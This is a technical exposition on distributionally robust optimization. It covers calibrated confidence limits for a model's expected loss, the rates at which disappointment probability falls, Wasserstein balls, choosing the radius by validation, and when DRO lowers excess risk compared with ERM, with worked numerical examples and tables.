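Owen's theorem requires independent samples and a finite, nonzero variance, but it doesn't require an upper limit on the loss. It is consistent with Bahadur and Savage's result that no useful confidence limit works for every distribution with a finite mean, because Owen's coverage approaches 95% for each distribution separately, but no sample size brings it close to 95% for all of them. For example, with 1,000 samples, the forecast for the earlier model that loses 10,000 on one case in 10,000 is zero 90% of the time.

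Rare mistakes cause a milder version of this problem even for the 0-1 loss. If a classifier's true error is 12%, the actual disappointment probability at 1,000 samples is about 5.2%, close to the nominal 5%. If the true error is 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 contains no mistakes 13.5% of the time. When that happens, the full forward ball gives a forecast of 0.14% and the ball restricted to observed outcomes gives zero, both below the true error.

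Lam stresses that the ball need not contain the true distribution. With $d$ possible outcomes, a ball that contains it needs a radius set by a chi-squared quantile with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, because all $d$ probabilities have to be plausible at once. For ten outcomes and 1,000 samples, that radius is 0.0085 at the 95% level, and the forecast in the running example is 14.3%. The smaller radius is enough because the bound only has to hold for one number, the model's expected loss.

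Lam tested this on a seller who orders 30 units of a product before knowing the demand. Each of 1,000 simulations drew 30 observations of demand. When the radius was large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution 95% of the time, the range contained the expected loss in 99.6% of simulations with five possible demand levels and in every simulation with ten or more. When the radius was based on one degree of freedom, the range contained the expected loss in 94% to 96% of simulations. For continuous demand, a ball that includes only distributions on the observed values can never contain the true distribution, but its range contained the expected loss in 91.9% of simulations with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50.

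### One model, the best model or all models

Owen's theorem covers one model fixed in advance. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, minimise the robust loss over the whole class, with the same radius, and show that the minimum is an upper confidence limit for the lowest population loss in the class. Their theorem holds for the reverse ball and for balls defined by many other divergences, because these divergences all have the same quadratic approximation near $P_n$. It assumes, among other things, that the models' parameters lie in a closed and bounded set and that the loss does not change too abruptly as they vary.

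The model that DRO chooses may have a higher population loss than the best model in the class. When the best model is unique, the chosen model converges to it as the sample grows, and the limit eventually covers both models' losses at the stated level. When several models are tied for best, coverage is lower, because an unusually low training loss for any of them is enough to lower the minimum. If ten classifiers have the same population error and make their mistakes independently, the coverage of a nominal 95% limit is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, by a formula from Duchi and colleagues.

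In the earlier example with a million equally good classifiers, the one that does best on the sample makes about 73 mistakes in 1,000, or 7.3%. With a radius of 0.00135, the forecast for its error rate is 8.7%, but its true error rate is 12%.

Lam's second theorem uses a larger radius to cover all models at once. Each model gets a standard normal variable, and these variables have the same correlations as the models' losses on the sample. Let $q_n$ be the 95th percentile of the largest squared variable. A forward ball on the data with radius $q_n/(2n)$ then gives ranges that contain every model's population loss simultaneously with probability approaching 95%.

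If all the models make the same mistakes, $q_n$ is 3.84, as for a single model. For a million classifiers with independent mistakes, it is about 29.7. At 1,000 samples, the larger value gives a radius of 0.0148 and a forecast of 15.9% after 100 mistakes, close to the 16.4% from the union bound. The method is therefore useful when the models' losses are strongly correlated. It requires a class that stays fixed as the sample grows and is simple enough for the central limit theorem to hold for all its models together. A network with far more parameters than samples is far from this large-sample limit.

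The calibration also fails when samples are dependent. Duchi and colleagues show that for many Markov chains, coverage depends on the ratio of the variance of a single loss to the limit of $n$ times the variance of the average loss. If the test set consists of video clips with ten almost identical frames each, the second quantity is about ten times the first, and a nominal 95% upper limit covers the true error about 70% of the time.

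### How fast should disappointment become rare?

Between a constant 5% and exponential decay lie many other demands, such as a disappointment probability of $1/n$. Bennouna and Van Parys worked out the best forecast for each. They describe a demand by a sequence $a_n$ and require that

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{a_n}\log \Pr\big(L_P(\theta) > \hat L(\theta,P_n,n)\big) \leq -1$$

for every model $\theta$ and every distribution $P$. The probability of disappointment then falls at least about as fast as $e^{-a_n}$. A demand of $1/n$ corresponds to $a_n = \log n$, and the exponential guarantee to $a_n = rn$.

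The form of the best forecast depends on how $a_n$ compares with $n$:

- If $a_n/n$ tends to zero while $a_n$ itself grows without limit, the best forecast is the training loss plus a variance penalty, $L_n(\theta) + \sqrt{2a_n/n}\;\sigma_n(\theta)$.
- If $a_n/n$ tends to a positive number $r$, it is the robust loss over the forward ball of radius $r$.
- If $a_n/n$ tends to infinity, it is the largest loss on any possible data point, whatever the sample looks like.

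"Best" here means that, for every model and every distribution that gives each outcome a positive probability, no other forecast that meets the demand has a smaller margin over the expected loss in the limit. The theorem assumes independent samples and finitely many outcomes. Forecasts must be bounded and must not become arbitrarily steep as the sample grows, and in the slowest regime their derivatives must meet the same conditions. The three forms are also optimal when the guarantee has to hold only for the model that minimises the forecast.

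In the third regime, the disappointment probability must fall faster than exponentially in $n$. Suppose a classifier is wrong 99% of the time. The probability that it shows an error rate near 10% on $n$ samples is roughly $e^{-3.82n}$, which is extremely small but falls only exponentially. The forecast must therefore allow for this classifier even when the observed error is 10%. The same argument applies to an error of 99.9% and to rates still closer to 100%, so the forecast must be 100%.

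The first regime rests on the theory of moderate deviations, which concerns errors larger than a few standard errors but still shrinking as the sample grows. For a fixed model with bounded loss,

$$\Pr\Big(L_n \leq L - \sqrt{\tfrac{2a_n}{n}}\,\sigma\Big) = e^{-a_n(1+o(1))}.$$

Cramér's rate for a small error $\varepsilon$ is close to $\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the margin $\sqrt{2a_n/n}\,\sigma$ and multiplying by $n$ gives an exponent of $a_n$. Higher moments of the loss become negligible as the errors shrink, leaving only the variance. No smaller margin is enough. Reducing it by 10%, for example, multiplies the exponent by $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the probability of disappointment no longer falls fast enough.

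The variance penalty failed the exponential guarantee because it adds no margin when the sample contains no mistakes. In the first regime this does no harm in the limit, because the guarantee required there is weaker than exponential, and the probability of a sample without mistakes falls exponentially with sample size for any classifier with a positive error rate. It can still matter at a given sample size. With a true error of 0.1% and a sample of 1,000, the penalty is zero 37% of the time, while a limit of $1/n$ on the probability of disappointment is one in a thousand.

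Bennouna and Van Parys also give a version for finite samples. For a fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, the population loss is at most

$$L_n(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{2a}{n}}\,\sigma_n(\theta) + \frac{14a}{3n}$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-a}$. At 95% confidence this gives 14.3% for the running example, well above Chernoff's limit. The last term accounts for most of the difference, and it is what protects a classifier with no observed mistakes.

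The next table shows the optimal forecast for each demand when the measured error is 10%. The first row uses the one-sided empirical-likelihood radius because a constant probability falls outside the three regimes.

| Demanded disappointment probability | Forecast at 1,000 samples | Forecast at 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6% | 10.05% |
| $1/n$ | 13.5% | 10.16% |
| $e^{-\sqrt{n}}$ | 17.5% | 11.34% |
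| $e^{-0.003n}$ | 12.5% | 12.48% |
| $e^{-n^2}$ | 100% | 100% |

At 1,000 samples, the forecast for $e^{-\sqrt n}$ is higher than the one for $e^{-0.003n}$, even though its regime is more lenient, because $\sqrt{n}$ exceeds $0.003n$ until about 111,000 samples. The regimes classify sequences by their limits, so the regime alone does not determine which forecast is lower for a given dataset.

The theorem also lets the user choose $a_n$. Someone who makes one decision from one dataset may be happy with a constant 5% chance of disappointment. Someone who retrains every week on a growing dataset, and wants the total number of disappointments to stay finite, needs a probability that falls faster than $1/n$. Requiring a probability of $1/n^2$ is enough for that and still lets the forecast converge.

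At a fixed failure probability of 5%, the ball must be larger to cover all models than to cover one. In Bennouna and Van Parys's first regime, the same penalty serves for both, because the ratio of the quantiles for the two cases tends to 1 as the failure probability falls. With ten outcomes, the 95% quantiles are 16.9 for containing the true distribution and 3.84 for a single mean, a ratio of 4.4. At a failure probability of one in a million, they are 44.8 and 23.9, a ratio of 1.9. This argument assumes a fixed number of outcomes, as the theorem does.

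A variance penalty can be hard to minimise because the standard deviation of the losses may not be convex in the parameters, even if each loss is. Bennouna and Van Parys show that the penalised loss equals a worst case over reweightings of the sample, as long as the penalty is small enough to keep all the weights non-negative. A worst case of convex functions is convex, so with a convex loss the problem becomes manageable once $a_n/n$ is small.

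### Wasserstein balls

Much of the DRO literature uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The order-2 version averages squared distances and takes the square root of the result. A Wasserstein ball around $P_n$ contains continuous distributions, so it can contain the true distribution even when the data are continuous.

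The simplest choice of radius $\rho$ makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Every model's robust loss is then at least its population loss. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explains why this works badly in high dimensions. If $k$ numbers describe each data point, the radius has to be of order $n^{-1/\max(2,k)}$, because $n$ samples leave gaps of about $n^{-1/k}$ between them, and turning the empirical distribution into the true one means moving probability across those gaps. With $k = 10$, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many samples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and $50{,}000^{-1/3072}$ is 0.996, so even the full training set of 50,000 images barely reduces the radius.

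As with Lam's ball, a reliable forecast does not require the ball to contain the true distribution. It is enough to bound the loss directly, and for one model the argument is short. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the distance between two data points. If a distribution $\nu$ has an expected loss at least $\varepsilon$ below the population loss, its Wasserstein distance from $P$ is then at least $\varepsilon/\Lambda$. Now assume that $P$ satisfies a transportation-information inequality,

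$$W(\nu,P)^2 \leq \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P) \qquad \text{for every } \nu,$$

with some constant $\tau$. Every such $\nu$ has a relative entropy of at least $\varepsilon^2/(\tau\Lambda^2)$. Cramér's rate is the smallest of these relative entropies, so Chernoff's bound gives

$$\Pr(L_n \leq L-\varepsilon) \leq \exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{\tau\Lambda^2}\Big).$$

A margin of $\rho\Lambda$ with $\rho = \sqrt{\tau\log(20)/n}$ is therefore enough for 95% confidence. The radius is of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension.

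The bound can still depend on the dimension through the constant $\tau$. For data in a set of diameter $D$, Pinsker's inequality gives $\tau = D^2/2$, and the bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality for losses with range $D\Lambda$. If all 3,072 numbers in an image lie between 0 and 1 and distance is Euclidean, $D$ is about 55. In the running example, suppose we record only whether each answer was right or wrong, and set the distance between those two outcomes to 1. A Wasserstein ball then allows a share $\rho$ of the samples to become mistakes, and the forecast is Hoeffding's 13.9%.

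Gao extends the argument to all models in the class by covering it with finitely many models, as in the uniform bounds for the training loss. Apart from logarithmic factors, the radius then grows with $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, and the bound adds a remainder of order $1/n$ to the robust loss. The small Inception network has more than 30 parameters for each of its 50,000 training images, so $\sqrt{p/n}$ is above 5. A second method replaces the parameter count with a measure of how well the class can fit random signs, which removes the dependence on dimension for some classes. The theorems also require conditions on the loss, such as a gradient that changes smoothly with the data, and data with tails about as light as a normal distribution's.

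*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder. With high probability, the robust loss is at least the population loss for every model at once, provided the radius lies between a lower limit of order $n^{-1/2}$ and an upper limit that hardly depends on $n$. The upper limit is roughly half of a critical radius, beyond which the adversary can move all the probability to some model's worst data point. That model's robust loss is then its largest possible loss, regardless of the data.

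The radius does not have to shrink, so a user can keep it larger than sampling error requires to also cover a change in the population. The guarantee then extends to every distribution in a slightly smaller Wasserstein ball around the true one.

The conditions are strict. The data must lie in a closed, bounded and convex set, and the losses must be twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives, which excludes the 0-1 loss. No model's loss may be nearly constant across the data, which also excludes the cautious model from the earlier example, whose loss is 0.11 on every case. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) removes the restrictions on the class of functions and on the cost of moving probability by dealing directly with the points where the robust loss is not smooth.

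Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, do without a distance between data points. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$L_Q(\theta) - L_n(\theta) \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every model } \theta,$$

subject to a limit on the size of the data. If the true distribution respects that limit, it belongs to the set exactly when no model's training loss is too low by more than $\varepsilon$. This is the event that one-sided uniform convergence requires, so the radius inherits its $n^{-1/2}$ rate from a uniform bound on the training loss. The class of models still matters, through the number of parameters inside a square root.

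The definition also caps the robust loss at $L_n(\theta) + \varepsilon$. If the adversary can reach this cap for every model, each model's robust loss exceeds $L_n(\theta)$ by the same $\varepsilon$, so minimizing it selects the same model as ERM.

The construction is widely applicable because any bound on the error of a single model's estimated loss can supply the radius. Fang and colleagues do this for moderately heavy tails, partly corrupted data, incomplete data and Markov chains. For a chain, the radius grows by a factor of up to $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)}$, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly consecutive observations depend on each other. The classifier that is wrong 56% of the time after a mistake and 6% after a correct answer has $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. Reaching the same radius therefore requires three times as much data, which agrees with the large-deviation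 calculation for that example. Their theory covers convex sets of decisions and piecewise linear losses, so it suits inventory problems better than neural networks.

### Choosing the radius by validation

Few people set the radius from these formulas. Gao notes that in practice they often use cross-validation. They train a model at each of several radii on part of the data, measure its loss on the rest, repeat this with different parts held out, and keep the radius with the lowest average loss. This is a sensible way to look for a good model, but the stated guarantee assumes that the radius was fixed before the sample was seen.

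When validation selects the radius, the guarantee for the smallest candidate still holds, provided it covers all models. A larger ball always gives a forecast at least as high, so if the forecast at the selected radius is too low, the forecast for the same model at the smallest radius is too low as well. No stronger guarantee holds in general. Suppose the candidates are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. At 1,000 samples, even for a fixed classifier, Chernoff's bound on the disappointment probability is 37%, the value for 0.001, whichever radius is selected. If zero is among the candidates, validation can select ERM, whose forecast is the plain training loss.

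Owen's guarantee fails on two counts when people validate the radius, because it assumes a fixed model as well as a fixed radius.

One remedy is to use two radii. The user picks the first by validation and uses it only to train the model. The user fixes the second in advance and uses it to compute the chosen model's robust loss. The procedure is valid whenever the guarantee for the second radius covers all models at once, as the finite-outcome bound does. The drawback is that such guarantees need a larger radius.

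Choosing the radius on an older, independent dataset also preserves the guarantee for the new sample, but the radius then determines the confidence level. If validation on the old data gives $r = 0.0005$, the bound for a fixed classifier at 1,000 new samples is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%.

The other remedy is to take the forecast from held-out data. Suppose someone trains 20 classifiers at 20 radii and compares them on 1,000 held-out samples, and the best makes 100 mistakes. Chernoff's bound, with a union bound over the 20 classifiers, gives a 95% upper limit of 13.6% on its error rate. If the chosen classifier also makes 100 mistakes on another 1,000 samples that played no part in training or selection, the exact binomial limit is 11.7%. Both limits are valid however the classifiers were trained, even if no ambiguity set was used.

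## Does a reliable upper bound mean a better model?

A robust loss that rarely falls below the out-of-sample loss doesn't guarantee that the model minimising it has a lower excess risk than the ERM model. DRO does lower the excess risk in some problems, mainly those in which a good model's loss varies little from case to case. In smooth problems with large samples, it cannot improve on ERM and often does slightly worse.

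Adding a large constant to every training loss also prevents disappointment, but the chosen model is the same as under ERM. Minimising a reliable forecast can even select the worst model. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and one model always has a loss of 0.9. If we forecast 0.9 for that model and 1 for all the others, the forecasts are never too low, but minimising them selects the model with a loss of 0.9, even if another has a loss of 0.1.

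To guarantee a good choice, the forecast also has to be close to the truth for a good model. Let $\theta^*$ be the best model and $\hat\theta$ the one with the lowest forecast $\hat L$. If no model disappoints, then $L(\hat\theta) \leq \hat L(\hat\theta) \leq \hat L(\theta^*)$, and therefore

$$L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) \leq \hat L(\theta^*) - L(\theta^*).$$

The excess risk is at most the margin the forecast adds to the best model's population loss. In the example above, that margin is 0.9, so the bad choice satisfies the inequality. Zeng and Lam use this argument to bound the excess risk of DRO, and they caution that a valid forecast is only an intermediate step. The inequality also doesn't show whether ERM would have done worse.

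### Error rates

With the 0-1 loss, DRO over a relative-entropy ball chooses the same classifier as ERM, because a classifier's robust loss depends only on its error rate and rises with it. At $r = 0.003$, for example, the robust loss over the forward ball is 12.5% for a classifier that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 and 13.6% for one that makes 110.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, under 0-1 loss, minimising the robust loss gives the same classifier as ERM for the reverse ball and many other divergences, unless the ball is so large that the robust loss reaches 100%. For the reverse ball, this happens when the training error is at least $e^{-r}$. At $r = 2.3$, every classifier with a training error above about 10% has a robust loss of 100%, so classifiers with training errors of 11% and 90% are ranked equally.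 The ERM classifier is still one of the minimisers in that case.

In practice people train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, and then DRO can change the result. A common substitute is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is positive if the prediction is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. With a reverse ball and a fixed temperature of 1, DRO minimises the average of

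$$e^{\log(1+e^{-m})} = 1 + e^{-m}.$$

This is the exponential loss plus a constant, so DRO here is ERM with a steeper loss. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models with a single numerical output. The logistic and exponential losses are both meant to produce a low error rate on the training distribution, but the exponential loss is much more sensitive to outliers. For a confident mistake with $m = -5$, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification.

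Someone may want a low robust error for its own sake, because the population may change after training. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) calculates how many samples are needed to make the worst error over a ball around the true distribution low. Here too, ERM needs close to the smallest possible number of samples, apart from logarithmic factors, but that number can be much larger than in ordinary learning.

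For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, a population error of $p$ becomes a worst-case error of

$$p + \sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. At $\rho = 0.5$, an error of 0.01% becomes about 1%. If the class contains a perfect classifier, bringing the worst-case error down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for the ordinary error. Without a perfect classifier, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case error also takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same power as in ordinary learning. A 2023 paper by Zhou and Liu had left open whether it might take as many as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

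The Cressie–Read family contains one divergence for each number $k > 1$, with chi-squared at $k = 2$ and the reverse relative entropy as the limit when $k$ approaches 1. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $k/(k-1)$, which is 3 at $k = 1.5$ and 11 at $k = 1.1$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the relative-entropy case open and suspect that no fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. In that case, with $r = 0.1$, a worst-case error of 1% requires a population error of about 1.7 in 10 million, and a worst-case error of 0.5% requires about 4 in a trillion.

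### Two models with graded losses

With graded losses, DRO and ERM can disagree. Suppose that on 1,000 samples model A has an average loss of 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and model B has an average of 0.105 with a standard deviation of 0.10. By the square-root formula, their robust losses at $r = 0.003$ are

$$0.100 + 0.0775 \times 0.30 = 0.123 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.105 + 0.0775 \times 0.10 = 0.113.$$

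ERM chooses A and DRO chooses B, as it would at any radius above about 0.0003.

The sample gives little evidence about which model is better. If their losses are independent, the difference of 0.005 is half a standard error. The next table gives each method's average excess risk over repeated samples of 1,000, for various true losses. The calculation assumes that the sample averages are independent and normal, and that the standard deviations are estimated without error.

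| True average losses | ERM | DRO, $r = 0.003$ |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.100, B 0.105 | 0.0015 | 0.0043 |
| A 0.105, B 0.100 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| Twenty models like A at 0.110, B 0.105 | 0.0050 | 0.0015 |

DRO favours the model with the steadier loss, which helps if that model is better and hurts otherwise. The benefit is more systematic in the bottom row, where the class contains twenty erratic models. One of them usually looks better than B by luck, so ERM selects B only about 1% of the time. DRO adds a penalty of 2.45 standard errors to each model's loss, which offsets much of this luck, and it selects B about 70% of the time.

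If A really is better by 0.005, a fixed radius of 0.003 makes DRO choose B no matter how much data there is. With a radius of $3/n$, DRO typically chooses A once there are more than about 9,600 samples.

### Variance penalties

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved when a penalty of this kind lowers the excess risk. Their method minimises

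$$L_n(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_n(\theta)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is the square-root formula with $\lambda = \sqrt{2rn}$. Let $V^*$ be the variance of the best model's loss, and let $C$ be a number that grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and with the confidence level. For losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable $\lambda$, the excess risk is then, with high probability, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{32\,V^* C}{n}} + \frac{22\,C}{n-1}.$$

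The proof follows the inequality at the start of this section. Apart from a term of order $1/n$, the penalised loss is a reliable forecast for every model at once. Its margin on the best model is proportional to the standard deviation of that model's loss. If that loss never varies, the excess risk falls like $1/n$ for a finite class of models.

ERM's excess risk can fall more slowly than the penalised method's. In one example, one model always has a loss of 1/2, and the other has a loss of 0 or 1 with an average of $1/2 + \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 samples, ERM picks the worse model about 26% of the time, while the penalised method with $\lambda = 2.5$ does so about 0.1% of the time. For every sample size $n$, there is an $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ at which ERM often picks the worse model, so no bound on its excess risk that covers all such problems can fall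 faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The advantage reverses if the variable model has an average loss of 0.49 instead. ERM then picks it about 74% of the time and the penalised method only about 3%. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that their method does worse when better models have more variable losses, but call this a "somewhat unnatural situation". It can arise when one model always makes moderate predictions and another makes confident ones that are usually right and occasionally very wrong.

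They also ran a simulation with 500 models. Each model had two equally likely losses, with a mean drawn from between 1/4 and 3/4 and a standard deviation drawn from between 0 and 1/4. Over 10,000 randomly generated problems, with 10 to 500 samples each, $\lambda = 2.5$ consistently gave lower excess risk than ERM. The improvement was small compared with the best model's loss of about 1/4.

Because the variance penalty need not be convex, Namkoong and Duchi, in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, minimise the worst case over a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho/n$ instead. Under suitable conditions on the class and on $\rho$, they prove that with high probability the chosen model satisfies

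$$L(\hat\theta) \leq \min_\theta\left\{L(\theta) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta,Z))}\right\} + \frac{c\rho}{n}$$

for some constant $c$. A model with a low average loss and a low variance therefore guarantees a small excess risk, even if it is not the best model.

Their example of a gap between the methods is estimating the median of data that take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. The value 0 has a small probability $\delta$, and the other two are equally likely. The loss of an estimate $\theta$ is $|\theta - x| - |x|$, so the best estimate is 0, and its loss is always zero. Estimates of $-1$ and 1 each have an excess risk of $\delta$. ERM picks one of them whenever more than half the sample has that value. With 1,000 samples and $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n} \approx 0.032$, this happens about 30% of the time.

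Namkoong and Duchi prove that with $\rho = 3\log n$ the robust estimate has an excess risk of at most $45\log(n)/n$, with probability at least $1 - 4/n$. At 1,000 samples this bound is 0.31, ten times the largest excess risk possible in the example, and it falls below $1/\sqrt{n}$ only at about 330,000 samples. The method does much better than the bound and chooses 0 practically every time. But it would also choose 0 if the value 1 had a probability of 52%. The best estimate would then be 1, and choosing 0 would have an excess risk of 0.04. ERM would correctly choose 1 about 89% of the time.

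They also tested the method on real data. One task was to predict where an HIV enzyme cuts a protein, using 6,590 examples, 1,360 of them cuts, with 50,960 features each. They trained with the logistic loss on nine tenths of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

| Method | Radius $\rho/n$ | Logistic loss on test data | Test error | Error on cuts | Error on non-cuts |
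|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| DRO, $\rho = 100$ | 0.017 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| DRO, $\rho = 1{,}000$ | 0.17 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| DRO, $\rho = 10{,}000$ | 1.7 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

DRO reduced the error rate, mostly on the rare class. However, it raised the logistic loss on the test data, and the theorem bounds the excess risk for that loss. The theorem therefore does not explain the lower error rate, which comes from a change in how the logistic loss stands in for the 0-1 loss. The largest radius also violates the theorem's condition that $\rho \leq n$.

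A second experiment sorted 804,414 Reuters news documents into four overlapping categories. For economics, the rarest category, ERM found 67.6% of the economics documents in the test data, and 89.0% of the documents it labelled as economics were labelled correctly. With $\rho = 100{,}000$ these figures were 76.8% and 86.6%. With $\rho = 1{,}000{,}000$ they were 79.7% and 74.8%. The average logistic loss rose here as well.

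### Very large classes of models

DRO can also help when the class is so rich that training losses are almost meaningless. Take the earlier sine-wave example, but add a model that always has a loss of 0.55 and give the waves losses of

$$0.6 + 0.4\sin(kz), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

ERM picks a wave that happens to be low at every data point, with a training loss near 0.2 and a population loss of 0.6. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, every wave has a robust loss of at least 0.6. The constant model has a robust loss of 0.55, so DRO picks the constant model, which is the best one.

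Zeng and Lam turn this idea into a bound that depends on the class only through its best model, so adding worse models does not change it. In general, the probability that the excess risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of two probabilities: that the ambiguity set misses the true distribution, and that it contains the true distribution but adds a margin of more than $\varepsilon$ to the best model's loss.

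Maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the averages of smooth functions can differ between two distributions, gives a concrete bound. When it is suitably scaled, a ball of radius $3.45/\sqrt{n}$ around the empirical distribution of $n$ samples contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, regardless of the data's dimension. The excess risk is then at most $6.9B/\sqrt{n}$, where $B$ bounds the roughness of the best model's loss as a function of the data. With 1,000 samples, the bound is $0.22B$.

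The bound no longer depends on the class, but its dependence on $B$ can be just as restrictive. If the best model itself oscillates rapidly, tiny changes in the data can raise its loss, and DRO may choose the constant model instead. With other distances, the bound depends on the dimension of the data again, because the ball has to contain the true distribution. *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2022) compares the two kinds of bound and finds that ERM's depends on the complexity of the class, while DRO's typically depends on either that complexity or the dimension. It proposes centring the ball on a simple fitted distribution, such as a normal one. The bound then depends on the complexity of that family of distributions, with an extra error if the family does not fit.

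### Smooth problems with large samples

In the standard statistical setting, with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data, ERM is hard to improve on. Lam proved in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) that no method in a broad group improves on ERM's excess risk to leading order. The group includes DRO with divergence balls or some Wasserstein balls, as well as ordinary penalties on the size of the parameters.

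The reason is visible with a single parameter. Let $H$ be the curvature of the population loss at the best value $\theta^*$. The ERM solution misses $\theta^*$ by about $Y/\sqrt{n}$, where $Y$ is normal with mean zero. DRO adds a shift $\lambda K$, where $K$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt{r}$ for a relative-entropy ball. The excess risk is then about

$$\frac{H}{2}\Big(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{n}} + \lambda K\Big)^2 = \frac{HY^2}{2n} + \frac{H\lambda K\,Y}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{H\lambda^2K^2}{2}.$$

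The term with $Y^2$ is the excess risk of ERM. The term with $\lambda^2$ is additional risk that DRO always incurs. The remaining term is equally likely to be positive or negative for any given $Y^2$, so it adds variability without changing the average.

If the radius shrinks faster than $1/n$, the extra terms are negligible and DRO matches ERM. If it shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and DRO is worse by a factor that grows with $n$. At a radius of order $1/n$, all three terms are similar in size, so DRO has a higher and more variable excess risk than ERM. Lam states the result as second-order stochastic dominance, which means that, in the limit, the average of any non-decreasing convex function of $n$ times the excess risk is no higher for ERM than for DRO.

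A calibrated confidence limit also requires a radius of order $1/n$. Suppose the task is to forecast the probability that the classifier in the running example is wrong. The loss of a forecast $\theta$ is $(\theta - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. After 100 mistakes in 1,000, ERM forecasts 10%. DRO forecasts the highest error rate in the ball, because for any forecast below 50% the adversary raises the expected loss most by making mistakes more common. At the one-sided 95% radius of 0.00135, the DRO forecast is 11.6%.

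If the true error rate is $p$, a forecast $\theta$ has excess risk $(\theta - p)^2$, which averages $p(1-p)/n$ for ERM and about $1 + 2rn = 3.7$ times that for DRO. The radius that makes the loss estimate suitably conservative also makes the forecast worse. With $r$ fixed at 0.003 and a true rate of 10%, DRO's excess risk approaches about 0.0006 as $n$ grows, while ERM's approaches zero.

The theorem requires independent samples, a radius that tends to zero, and solutions that change smoothly with the data and the radius. The best model must lie in the interior of the class, or the same constraints must bind for the estimated and the best solutions. The shift must also affect the population loss to second order; otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive.

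Ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of a model's coefficients, is only an apparent counterexample. With a suitable penalty it reduces the average excess risk, but Lam explains that the reduction is of order $1/n^2$, while the excess risk is of order $1/n$. The same penalty changes the excess risk on individual samples by order $n^{-3/2}$, which outweighs the gain.

The variance-penalty results do not contradict the theorem either. Maurer and Pontil compare two separate models and make the problem harder as the sample size grows. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the probability that ERM picks the wrong model falls exponentially with the sample size. The median example has a kink at the best estimate, so its solutions do not change smoothly.

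Small samples, very large models and distribution shift also fall outside the theorem. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) studied a related method that accepts a slightly higher training loss so that its loss rises slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. In their experiments, the method consistently beat ERM with small samples and under shift. For DRO, Iyengar and colleagues point out that a valid upper bound on the loss after a shift does not show that the chosen model has lower excess risk than the alternatives.

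### Lower variance for a small increase in the average

A user may accept a slightly higher average loss if the losses vary less. Jun-ya Gotoh, Michael Kim and Andrew Lim studied how to set the radius for this purpose in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017). According to Zeng and Lam's description of this line of work, the DRO solution's lower loss variance compensates for its higher average loss.

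A small shift away from the best model lowers the standard deviation of the loss more than it raises the average, because the population loss is flat near its minimum. The average rises with the square of the shift, while the standard deviation falls in direct proportion to it. In the forecasting task, where the true error rate is 10%, the ERM forecast of 10% has an average loss of 0.0900 and a standard deviation of 0.240.

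| Radius | Forecast | Increase in average loss | Decrease in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 12.5% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.012 | 15.3% | 3.1% | 13% |

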